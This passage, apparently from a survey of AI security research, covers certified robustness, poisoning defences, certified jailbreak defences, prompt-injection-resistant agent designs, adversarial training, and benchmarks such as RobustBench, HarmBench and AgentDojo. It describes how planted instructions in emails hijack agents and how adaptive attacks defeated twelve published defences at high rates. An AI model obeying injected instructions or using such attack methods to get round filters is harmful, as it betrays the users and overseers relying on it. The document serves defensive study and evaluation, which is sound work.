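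These radii are small. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1.0 allows an attacker to change a thousand pixels by 8 steps each on the 255-step brightness scale. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and a change of the same size spread evenly over them would move each by less than one step. An attacker who could move every value by 8 steps, the budget used for the CIFAR-10 estimates, could shift the image a distance of about 12. The certificates don't cover such an attack, or a sticker or a tilted camera, so g may or may not withstand them.

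### Better certificates since 2019

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues had to train theirs on noise. Researchers later put a denoiser in front of the classifier instead, which lets them use one already trained on clean photographs. The most successful denoisers have been diffusion models, image generators that work by removing noise. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to do both jobs in a single pass. They compared certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images:

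| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original smoothing | 49.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% | 1 min 20 s |
| Diffusion denoiser and separate classifier | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% | 3 min 52 s |
| Single network, 10,000 noisy copies | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% | 6 s |
| Deeper single network, 100,000 copies | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 1 min 41 s |

The improvement over 2019 is large, especially at the larger radii. The ranking among the recent methods is less certain, partly because each percentage is based on 500 images and has a sampling error of about four points either way. Lei and colleagues also re-ran the diffusion method with a classifier that scores 81.35% on clean ImageNet images, whereas *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which follows the inventors' setup, uses one that scores 88.6%. A stronger classifier would probably have narrowed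 or reversed the gap.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, claim a new record for the diffusion approach. They noticed that a denoiser misjudges the noise and leaves small errors in the image that the classifier never saw in training, so they trained the classifier on the most damaging of these. Diffusion methods still appear to lead. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) ranks them above its own method on ImageNet, but reports that its method runs 9 to 12 times faster.

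Other researchers have tried to avoid the computation that sampling requires. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, run the network once, approximate how noise would spread through it, and draw the votes from that approximation. They report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. They also give a theoretical argument that the certificates remain valid, but the approximation treats the network as nearly linear around the input, which is most plausible for small noise. The confidence interval on the votes accounts for sampling error but not for the difference between the approximation and the real network. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote and then calibrates it, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. A buyer has more to check with either method than with the original, whose proof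 treats the network as a black box.

A limit on how fast a model's score can change also gives a certificate. Suppose the sign of the score decides between two classes, and the score changes by at most K per unit of change in the input (K is an upper limit on the model's Lipschitz constant). If an input's score has absolute value s, no change to the input smaller than s/K can alter the label. A tight value for K is hard to find. Multiplying the limits for the separate layers gives a valid K, but it may be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. For example, ten layers with a limit of 2 each give a K of 1,024, so the certified radius for a score of 0.8 is less than 0.001.

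*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) deals with this by building the network from operations that never increase distances, so K is 1 however many layers the network has. The certificate is then deterministic, so it needs no votes and has no 0.1% chance of error. The largest model, with 2 billion parameters, reaches a certified accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet and an ordinary accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 14.2% and 18.8% for an earlier design of the same type. The 22.4% is less than half the certified accuracy of the best smoothed network in the table above. A second model, trained for a radius of 0.14, reaches 41.2% certified accuracy at that radius and 57.0% ordinary accuracy.

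Certified accuracy seems to depend partly on model size. In a test on 400 ImageNet categories, Hu and colleagues kept the depth fixed and quadrupled the width, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers made no difference. The gain from width agrees with the direction of Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, under which smooth models need many parameters, but it doesn't test the formula.

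Certified accuracy can rise without the classifier becoming harder to attack, because a tighter proof can certify more images. Cohen and colleagues applied their formula and two older, looser ones to the same smoothed classifier, and theirs certified more images. Someone comparing two systems by their certificates therefore has to check whether the proofs are equally tight.

### Certificates against poisoned training data

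Like smoothing, Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020) relies on a vote, but it protects against changes to the training set rather than to the input.

The method splits the training examples into k separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. The method labels a new image with the class that gets the most votes from the k models.

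Adding or removing one training example changes one part, and so at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30. After 20 additions or removals, the vote could be 50 to 50, so the label stays the same if ties go to the original winner. If ties go to the runner-up, the certificate covers only 19 additions or removals. Altering an existing example counts as a removal plus an addition, so the certificate covers 10 altered examples, or 9 if ties go to the runner-up.

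The certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything, including the rule for assigning examples, and aims every poisoned example at a different model. But it requires training to be exactly repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random numbers used for each part.

| Training data | Parts | Ordinary accuracy | Changes withstood at 50% certified accuracy | Total training time on one GPU |
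|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST, 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| German road signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 89.20% | 20 | 2.2 hours |

(The last column multiplies the reported time per part by the number of parts, and an owner with many processors could train the parts at the same time.)

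Accuracy falls because each model sees so little data. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model learns from about 20 digits and is right only half the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. The photographs in CIFAR-10 are harder to classify. With 50 parts, each model learns from about 1,000 images, and nine changes are 0.018% of the training set. Using more parts raises the largest possible lead in the vote, but the models become so inaccurate that the actual leads shrink. Every prediction also requires running all the models.

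The guarantee becomes far stronger if the attacker can change labels but not images, because each model can then learn what images look like from the whole training set and use its own part only for the labels. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this version has an ordinary accuracy of 89.02%, and its certified accuracy is 50% against an attacker who changes 392 labels. Most of the gain comes from trusting the images, which may be reasonable for the owner's own photographs but not for pictures collected from the web.

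*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee extends to backdoors as long as the trigger wouldn't fool a system trained on clean data. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable backdoors, which concerns a client inspecting a model that a dishonest supplier trained. Here the owner trains the model, and only the data are suspect.

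Researchers may not be able to improve partitioning by much. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each example to train several models. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partitioning is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn from as few examples as possible. The argument depends on an unproven conjecture. If the conjecture is true, most further progress will have to come from models that need less data.

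### Certificates for language models

Text has no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness, so researchers have had to choose something else to bound. One method, SmoothLLM, makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its certificate. If each altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, independently of the others, the chance that the attack fails overall is

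Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 80%, the defence holds 99.4% of the time. With α = 40% it holds only 37% of the time, slightly worse than a single altered copy.

The certificate therefore depends on α. To calculate α, the proof assumes that the prompt ends in a string added by the attacker, and that the attack always fails once k or more characters of this string have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds. It tested two known attacks, one that searches for character strings and one that relies on the prompt's meaning. Their success rates fell gradually as more characters changed and didn't reach zero at any k. The paper replaces the assumption with a failure probability estimated from such tests. This is more realistic,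 but it gives up the main advantage of a certificate, because an attack outside the tests may behave differently.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, assume a limit on the number of places where an attacker changes the text. Their method makes many copies of the prompt, deletes random parts of each, and combines the results. In a hypothetical example, each copy keeps 10 words out of 100, and the attacker has changed six. About 52% of the copies then contain none of the changed words, so if the model refuses all of those copies, most of the results are refusals. With seven changed words the share falls to 47%, and a majority is no longer guaranteed.

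A model that sees a tenth of a prompt will often misunderstand it, so Cheng and colleagues also train theirs to cope with missing text. They report that on Llama-3, an open-weight model, the success rate of one class of attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests. These test results don't measure how many requests have a certificate or how large the certified changes are.

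More fundamentally, the certificate can show that the model will still refuse a request after someone edits six words, but it does not cover a completely different prompt with the same aim.

Poisoning certificates avoid this problem because they count training examples. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) claims the first such guarantees for generated text, including an agent's tool calls and a model's behaviour after training on instructions or human preferences.

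### Agents that are secure by design

A developer can also accept that some attacks on the model will succeed and design the rest of the system to limit the harm. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to prompt injection.

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to find a plumber's invoice and pay it. In CaMeL, one model receives the user's request but never the emails. It writes a short program that searches the inbox, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and fills in those values. If an email contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, it may mislead the second model, but that model can't add a forwarding step to the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks those origins against the user's policies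 before each action.

The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes, but not whether the emails are true. The agent could still pay a forged invoice with the attacker's account number, because the user asked it to pay an invoice. A policy could require confirmation for any account number taken from an email, but this would interrupt the user more often. A summary can also repeat a false statement from an email.

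Garby and Gordon (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under prompt injection. Because the checks can be turned off, they are closer to an outside safeguard than to part of the system's intrinsic security. The separation between CaMeL's two models does count towards intrinsic security because it is part of how the system is built, even though it makes neither model harder to fool.

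Garby and Gordon also complain that developers of such systems easily make mistakes in tracking where data came from, and that deliberate exceptions to the rules are hard to audit. They designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label for its origin and every step of a computation passes the labels on. They proved the language's properties in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their agent, with enforcement always on, did about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL without its checks. Attacks on it succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Those two failures show that what a theorem about information flow rules out needn't exactly match what a benchmark counts as a successful attack.

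An agent that keeps working for the same user can also save a planted instruction in a note today and read it back next week. *SPA* (2026) addresses this by having the agent write a complete plan before it uses any tool, and by keeping the labels on stored data from one request to the next. It also extends AgentDojo to sequences of requests, and finds that delayed attacks occur and that strict enforcement makes the agent less useful.

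In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proposes a standard for proving such systems secure. He compares an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitoring but never obeys outside text. The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one wouldn't also leak. Forbidding outside text to influence the agent at all would be too strict, because a useful agent has to act on what it reads.

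Dongol gave computer-checked proofs that an agent meets this standard if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses the tools an injection could misuse. If sending email is one of those tools, the agent can't answer a message after opening it. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers only one tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. A real attacker could try to plant an instruction that takes several calls to carry out, and whether a real model obeys may depend on what it has just read.

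## Attack experiments on image classifiers

Most of what researchers know about how training affects security comes from attack experiments. Researchers train classifiers in different ways, attack each one as hard as they can and compare robust accuracy. The most common test uses the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a 255-step scale. The figures below refer to this test unless another dataset or limit is given.

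### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's parameters θ to reduce its loss L, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst version of each image that the attacker could produce:

min over θ of E [ max over δ of L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ], where every value in δ lies between −ε and +ε

Here x is an image, y its label, δ the attacker's change, and E an average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeats one step:

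δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of L) )

The gradient shows, for each colour value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attack moves every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that increases the loss. If a value is then more than ε from the original, the attack sets it back to that limit. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) started from a random change to the image and took ten steps, with α set to 2 brightness levels and ε to 8. After the attack, the developer updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked image and repeats the process with the next batch.

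An adversarial training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. If running an image through the network once takes one unit of computation, an ordinary training step takes about three units. A full adversarial step takes 27, including about 20 for ten attack steps.

Adversarial training greatly improves robust accuracy. In late 2020, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed a network with ordinary training that had an ordinary accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%. A network of the same type that Madry and colleagues had trained adversarially in 2018 had an ordinary accuracy of 87.14% and a robust accuracy of 44.04%. Neither used extra training data. The second network was slightly deeper, but that is very unlikely to explain a 44-point difference, so the results are strong evidence that the training algorithm affects intrinsic security.

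### Defences that hid their gradients

Many other defences once seemed to do as well or better. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Each was presented as able to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the three researchers called obfuscated gradients, and adversarial training was one of the two that didn't. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

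If a defence rounds every colour value before passing the image to the classifier, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Projected gradient descent then fails because it has no direction to follow. But many of the images that cause errors remain, because a change that pushes a value past a rounding threshold still reaches the classifier.

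Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the defence as designed but calculating the gradient as if the rounding step were a smooth function. Against defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They also listed signs that an attack is flawed. One is that an attacker who can see inside the model does worse than one who can only query it. Another is that an attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change, since it could then replace the whole picture.

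Researchers began to include adaptive attacks in their papers, but defences that passed these tests could still be broken. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 of the published defences they examined, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their designers. They chose the defences to illustrate different mistakes, so the result doesn't estimate how often published defences fail. It does show that researchers can fail to find effective attacks on a defence they designed themselves.

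### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take a lot of work, and their results are hard to compare because each defence is tested with a different attack. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose. Some use gradients, and at least one uses only the model's outputs. An image counts as correctly classified only if none of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it.

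The RobustBench leaderboard ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced it, reports that when AutoAttack's developers tested published defences, they measured lower robustness than the original publication had claimed in almost every case. Four defences with accuracies of 89% to 94% on unaltered images scored between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack.

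A fixed attack can also miss a model's weaknesses, so RobustBench restricts which models it accepts, to keep out defences that merely disable gradient-based attacks. It also invites outsiders to submit adaptive tests. These tests seem to make little difference for models that meet the restrictions. For five entries on the 2020 leaderboard, the original paper reported a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack found, by at most 0.06 percentage points.

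*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) compares AutoAttack with the best result from a large pool of attacks on 30 robust classifiers, based on the smallest successful change to each image. Its index is the share of the pool's total reduction in robustness, across all budgets, that a single attack achieves. AutoAttack scored at least 98% on every model when the limit applied to each colour value, and its lowest score was about 94% when the limit applied to straight-line distance. The standard figures are therefore close to what the best known attacks can achieve, though nobody knows how far those attacks are from the true worst case.

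### Model size, data and data quality

By 2023 the best score on the leaderboard was 71%. To find out why it wasn't higher, Bartoldson and colleagues studied what makes these classifiers robust. In more than 230 training runs, they trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million artificial images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, which varied in quality.

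They measured image quality by FID, a standard score for how far a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. A score of 0 would mean no measurable difference, and their generators ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. They then fitted a formula for the loss of a network with N parameters and D training images:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. E′ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. Image quality affects the last two terms:

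B′ = B (1 + FID)^ζ and E′ = E (1 + FID)^ε

The fitted values were A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16, where ε is a fitted exponent, not the attacker's budget. Poorer images raise the loss that can never be removed and shrink the part that more images could remove, so adding poor images helps less than adding good ones.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line to convert loss into accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. With that, one can work out what the formula predicts when only one cause changes at a time:

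| Parameters | Training images | FID | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 71% |
| 122 million | 100 million | 1.65 | 70% |
| 316 million | 10 million | 1.65 | 65% |
| 316 million | 100 million | 6.79 | 65% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 1.65 | 84% |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0 | 90% |

(These accuracies are for a cheaper attack than AutoAttack, which usually gives a result about one point lower.)

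Replacing the best generator with a mediocre one reduces intrinsic security about as much as discarding nine-tenths of the images. Data therefore affects security even when no example has been tampered with and the algorithm stays the same. A leaderboard comparison also supports this, with two networks of identical design, both from October 2020, scoring 65.87% with extra training data and 57.14% without it.

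Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to five of the seven image sets, and it accurately predicted the losses on the other two. It also implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of training data used. They used the same computation to train a network less than a third of the size, which reached 71.59%, about a point higher. A larger run with 366 million parameters and 500 million training samples reached 73.71%, a record at the time.

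The predicted plateau near 90% is much less certain. It assumes perfect artificial images, which nobody has, and a network and dataset of infinite size. The formula extrapolates from classifiers that score in the low seventies or below. A second formula, designed to handle the poorest images better, has a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which the same conversion turns into 87%. Since a reasonable change of formula moves the estimate by 3 points, the actual error could easily be larger.

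Even if the estimated plateau is right, no one will reach it by scaling alone. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, given unlimited images as good as CIFAR-10's own. That is roughly 3,000 years of computation on 25,000 high-end processors, and close to a billion times what their record model needed. They recommend looking for better training methods or network designs, which could reduce the figure.

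### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether a perfect score was possible. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three people labelled those attacked images and said whether they were confident, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

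The people were right about 64% of the time on the attacked images. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, their overall score would be 90.46%, very near the predicted plateau. GPT-4's score would be 85.31%.

Some of the attacked photographs had visibly changed. In one, a horse now looked like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four raters chose the official label, or one chose it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The other invalid images did not clearly show anything.

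If an attack makes an image of a horse look like a dog, the answer "dog" is arguably correct, but the benchmark counts it as an error. The test's ceiling is therefore below 100%, at about 90% to 93% on these figures. This also qualifies the argument of Schmidt and colleagues that people usually recognise adversarial images without difficulty. Their argument seems to hold for attacks on fragile classifiers, but attacks on robust classifiers have to alter features that people also use.

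The exact ceiling is uncertain. All three raters belonged to the research team. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, which means that the raters also misread more than a tenth of the unaltered photographs. Those mistakes, which the attack didn't cause, may account for 3 or 4 of the roughly 10 points that separate people from a perfect score. On the other hand, AutoAttack targeted the network, not the raters, who would probably do worse against an attack aimed at them.

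Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Using this score to compare models unfairly favors their model, because they looked for invalid images only among those it had misclassified, so removing them could only raise its score. A fair comparison would need people to check attacked images from every model, including those the models classified correctly.

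### How much computation buys

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, had approached the question through computation alone. They trained 320 classifiers, varying the size of the network, the form of the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether to add a million artificial images. They then took the best result at each level of computation and fitted a curve:

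robust accuracy = C × (operations)^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023. A classifier with 60% accuracy would rise to about 61.4%, or to about 66% with ten thousand times the computation. Electricity use rose almost in proportion to computation. Debenedetti and colleagues say that ordinary accuracy grows much faster with computation, but they don't give a comparable exponent, so the size of the difference is unclear.

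The curve describes one set of training recipes over a hundredfold range of computation and doesn't establish a general law. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% the next year, using hundreds of millions of artificial images instead of one million. Debenedetti and colleagues had already seen signs that more images help, because their models gained more from computation when they had the extra images. Both studies indicate that a developer can't achieve high robustness through computation alone.

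Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a published classifier with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58%. They followed the paper and its code closely but got only 59.92%. By their own curve, raising accuracy by that much takes more than a hundred times the computation. Small undocumented details of training can evidently affect robust accuracy as much as the factors under study, and they did not repeat runs to measure how much results vary by chance. For these reasons, differences of a point or two between recipes deserve some suspicion.

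### The leaderboard in 2026

The record has hardly moved since. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers, and found that the newest entry dated from 2024. One method led all four rankings:

| Test | Leader's robust accuracy | Leader's ordinary accuracy | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
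| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in straight-line distance | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The leader on the first test makes about 13 times as many mistakes on ordinary photographs as the best ordinary classifier, partly because their network designs differ. Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, though about half of the matches were approximate. On ordinary images, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on the first test, 3.5 on the second, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues allows for a conflict between robustness and accuracy, but these averages can't establish whether the loss is unavoidable or due to weaknesses in present methods.

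The leading method, *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), modifies trained networks without retraining them. It replaces any value inside the network that is close to its average over the training data with that average. The idea is that small variations around the average carry little information about what the picture shows, but an attacker can exploit them. This raised the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

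The extra 1.57 points may not all be real. Replacing a range of values with a single number creates a flat region. Amini and colleagues note that no gradient passes through it, which is why they add the step after training. Flat regions were one of the things that misled testers before 2018. Amini and colleagues also chose the region's width by searching for the highest measured robustness, and such a search would favour a width that only weakened the attack. AutoAttack's gradient-free component offers some protection against this error, and the underlying network was already robust. Whether the whole gain is real depends on how the method performs against attacks that replace the flat region with a smooth function when calculating the gradient.

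### Attacks that the classifier did not train on

A classifier trained against one kind of change may be weak against another. If colour values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a limit of 0.5 on the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images lets an attacker change a single value by 127 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about 2 steps each. Training that limits changes to 8 steps per value does not include the 127-step change.

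Scionis and colleagues found that the choice of budget also affects the rankings. When they moved away from RobustBench's standard budget for straight-line distance, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places. On ImageNet, with a limit on the change to each pixel value, all ten models shifted by at least two places. A buyer who picks the top model at 8/255 may therefore get one that is less robust than others at different budgets. Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the whole curve of accuracy against budget, which avoids an arbitrary choice of budget but still requires choosing a distance measure.

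RobustBench's rankings don't cover attacks that change only a few pixels but may change them completely, and measurements of robustness to these attacks are less settled. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested a new attack of this type on ImageNet with limits of 20, 50 and 100 pixels. The new attack lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 to 13.9 points more than Sparse-RS, an established attack, so an evaluation using only Sparse-RS would have overestimated the security of those models by at least that much. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard under three distance measures and reports worst-case failures that a test with only one measure misses.

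Researchers can separate causes well in these experiments because they can change only the training method or only the data, then attack every version in the same way. This is how they established that adversarial training works, that more and better images help, and that increasing network size alone gives diminishing returns. No other evidence on intrinsic security allows such close control.

Attack experiments are much weaker as forecasts of what will happen to a deployed classifier. Suppose a website uses one to block banned photographs. An uploader can crop the picture or try a different one, and a robust accuracy of 75% gives no estimate of how often either would work. The figure could also be too pessimistic, because most uploaders can't see the classifier's parameters and have a limited number of attempts. To predict the site's losses, its owner would need to know what real uploaders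 try and how often.

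## Automated attack tests on language models and agents

Someone who wants a chatbot to help with a crime can send it any text, so testers of language models cannot use a pixel budget and have to set other limits on the attacker. An automated test needs a list of goals, at least one attack program, a judge that decides which attacks worked, and a cap on the number of attempts. A success rate reported without these details is nearly meaningless, because changing one of them can change the rate by tens of percentage points.

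### A fixed list of harmful requests

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench*, one of the most widely used tests for jailbreaks. They had found that earlier papers on automated attacks used at least nine different set-ups, with so little overlap that nobody could tell which attack was strongest. Their test lists 510 goals for an attacker, on topics such as cybercrime, weapons and harassment. They drew on the usage policies of four AI companies to write the list, and left out requests that many people would have an honest reason to make. A hundred of the goals come with specific background material, such as details about the person a misleading email is for, so that they are hard to achieve with a search engine. One of the researchers tried a sample of these on Google and could answer none of them, compared with half of a sample from an older list.

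An attack program turns each goal into one or more prompts, the model responds to each prompt, and the judge marks each response as a success or a failure. The success rate for a goal is the share of its responses marked as successes.

For most goals, the judge is another language model, which Mazeika and colleagues trained to agree with human labels. It counts a response as a success if it is a clear attempt at what the attacker wanted, even if the result is useless, such as a malicious program that doesn't run. This keeps a model from appearing secure just because it does the task badly. It also means the success rate doesn't measure how much harm the responses could do.

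Under an older scoring method, a setting as minor as the maximum response length could change measured success rates by up to 30%. Judges also make mistakes, and several earlier ones failed on simple cases, such as a model that first refuses and then complies. Suppose the true success rate is 1% and the judge wrongly marks 2% of failed attacks as successes. The measured rate is then about 3%, most of it due to judging error.

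Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks on 33 models and found that each attack did badly against at least one model. Every model also did badly against at least one attack, so a good score against one attack is weak evidence that a model will resist another.

### Agents that read hostile text

HarmBench treats the user as the attacker. In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, and the usual benchmark is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Garby and Gordon used to test their agent. It contains a mock office, team chat, travel agency and bank, each with invented data and working tools. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and hides the attacker's text somewhere the agent is likely to read it. The office has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals, which makes 240 pairs, and the four environments together have 629.

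After the agent finishes, ordinary code inspects the mock environment to check whether the money was transferred or the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

For AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues report how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes correctly under attack, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. In 2024, the models they tested solved fewer than 66% of the tasks without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't find this very surprising, because a weak model often obeys the planted instruction and then fails to carry it out. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo can therefore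 reflect incompetence rather than resistance to attack, a problem that HarmBench's judging rule mostly avoids. One way to check whether a model is capable of the attacker's goal is to give it that goal as though the user had asked for it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this check and puts AgentDojo's current size at more than 900 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals.

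The benchmark is still in use, though researchers now supplement it with harder ones. *StepGuard* (2026) uses it alongside AgentDyn, which has longer tasks. Some of AgentDyn's third-party instructions help the user, so an agent can't do well by ignoring all of them.

### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, but many researchers have tested their defences only against the ones it came with. In October 2025 a team that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind examined what such tests are worth. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero. They used attack programs that observe how the defended system responds and keep revising the attack. The outcome was much like that of the earlier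 re-tests of image defences:

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | about 95% success or more |
| Training the model against attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% success |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | about 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
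| Check that relies on a secret | MELON, Data Sentinel | 95% for MELON; against Data Sentinel, the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to rank the defences by these figures. They tested each defence on the benchmark its designers had used, or a similar one, and the attacker's goal varied. The attacker only had to make the model print a chosen phrase to defeat StruQ, but had to obtain harmful content to defeat RPO.

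The figures also apply to an attacker with plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether each defence could be broken rather than how hard it was to break, so an ordinary criminal might succeed much less often. They left out CaMeL and similar agents, which fix their plan before reading outside text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the test cases. They add that such designs suit only some tasks.

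Only the three defences in the second row change the model itself, so they are the most relevant to intrinsic security. The filters are safeguards outside the model, and they can reduce the number of ordinary tasks it completes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without the Protect AI filter and 39% with it.

Nasr and colleagues also attacked four models with no added defence, using 80 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo. "Fixed attack" below means the standard one supplied with the benchmark, and the adaptive search could query the model up to 800 times per pair:

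| Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

(The median covers only the pairs on which the search succeeded.)

These rows are easier to compare than the defences because they all used the same benchmark and search. GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks best. It also did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 9 to 52 percentage points, under all seven added defences that Nasr and colleagues tried on both models. The choice of base model evidently still matters after a developer adds a defence.

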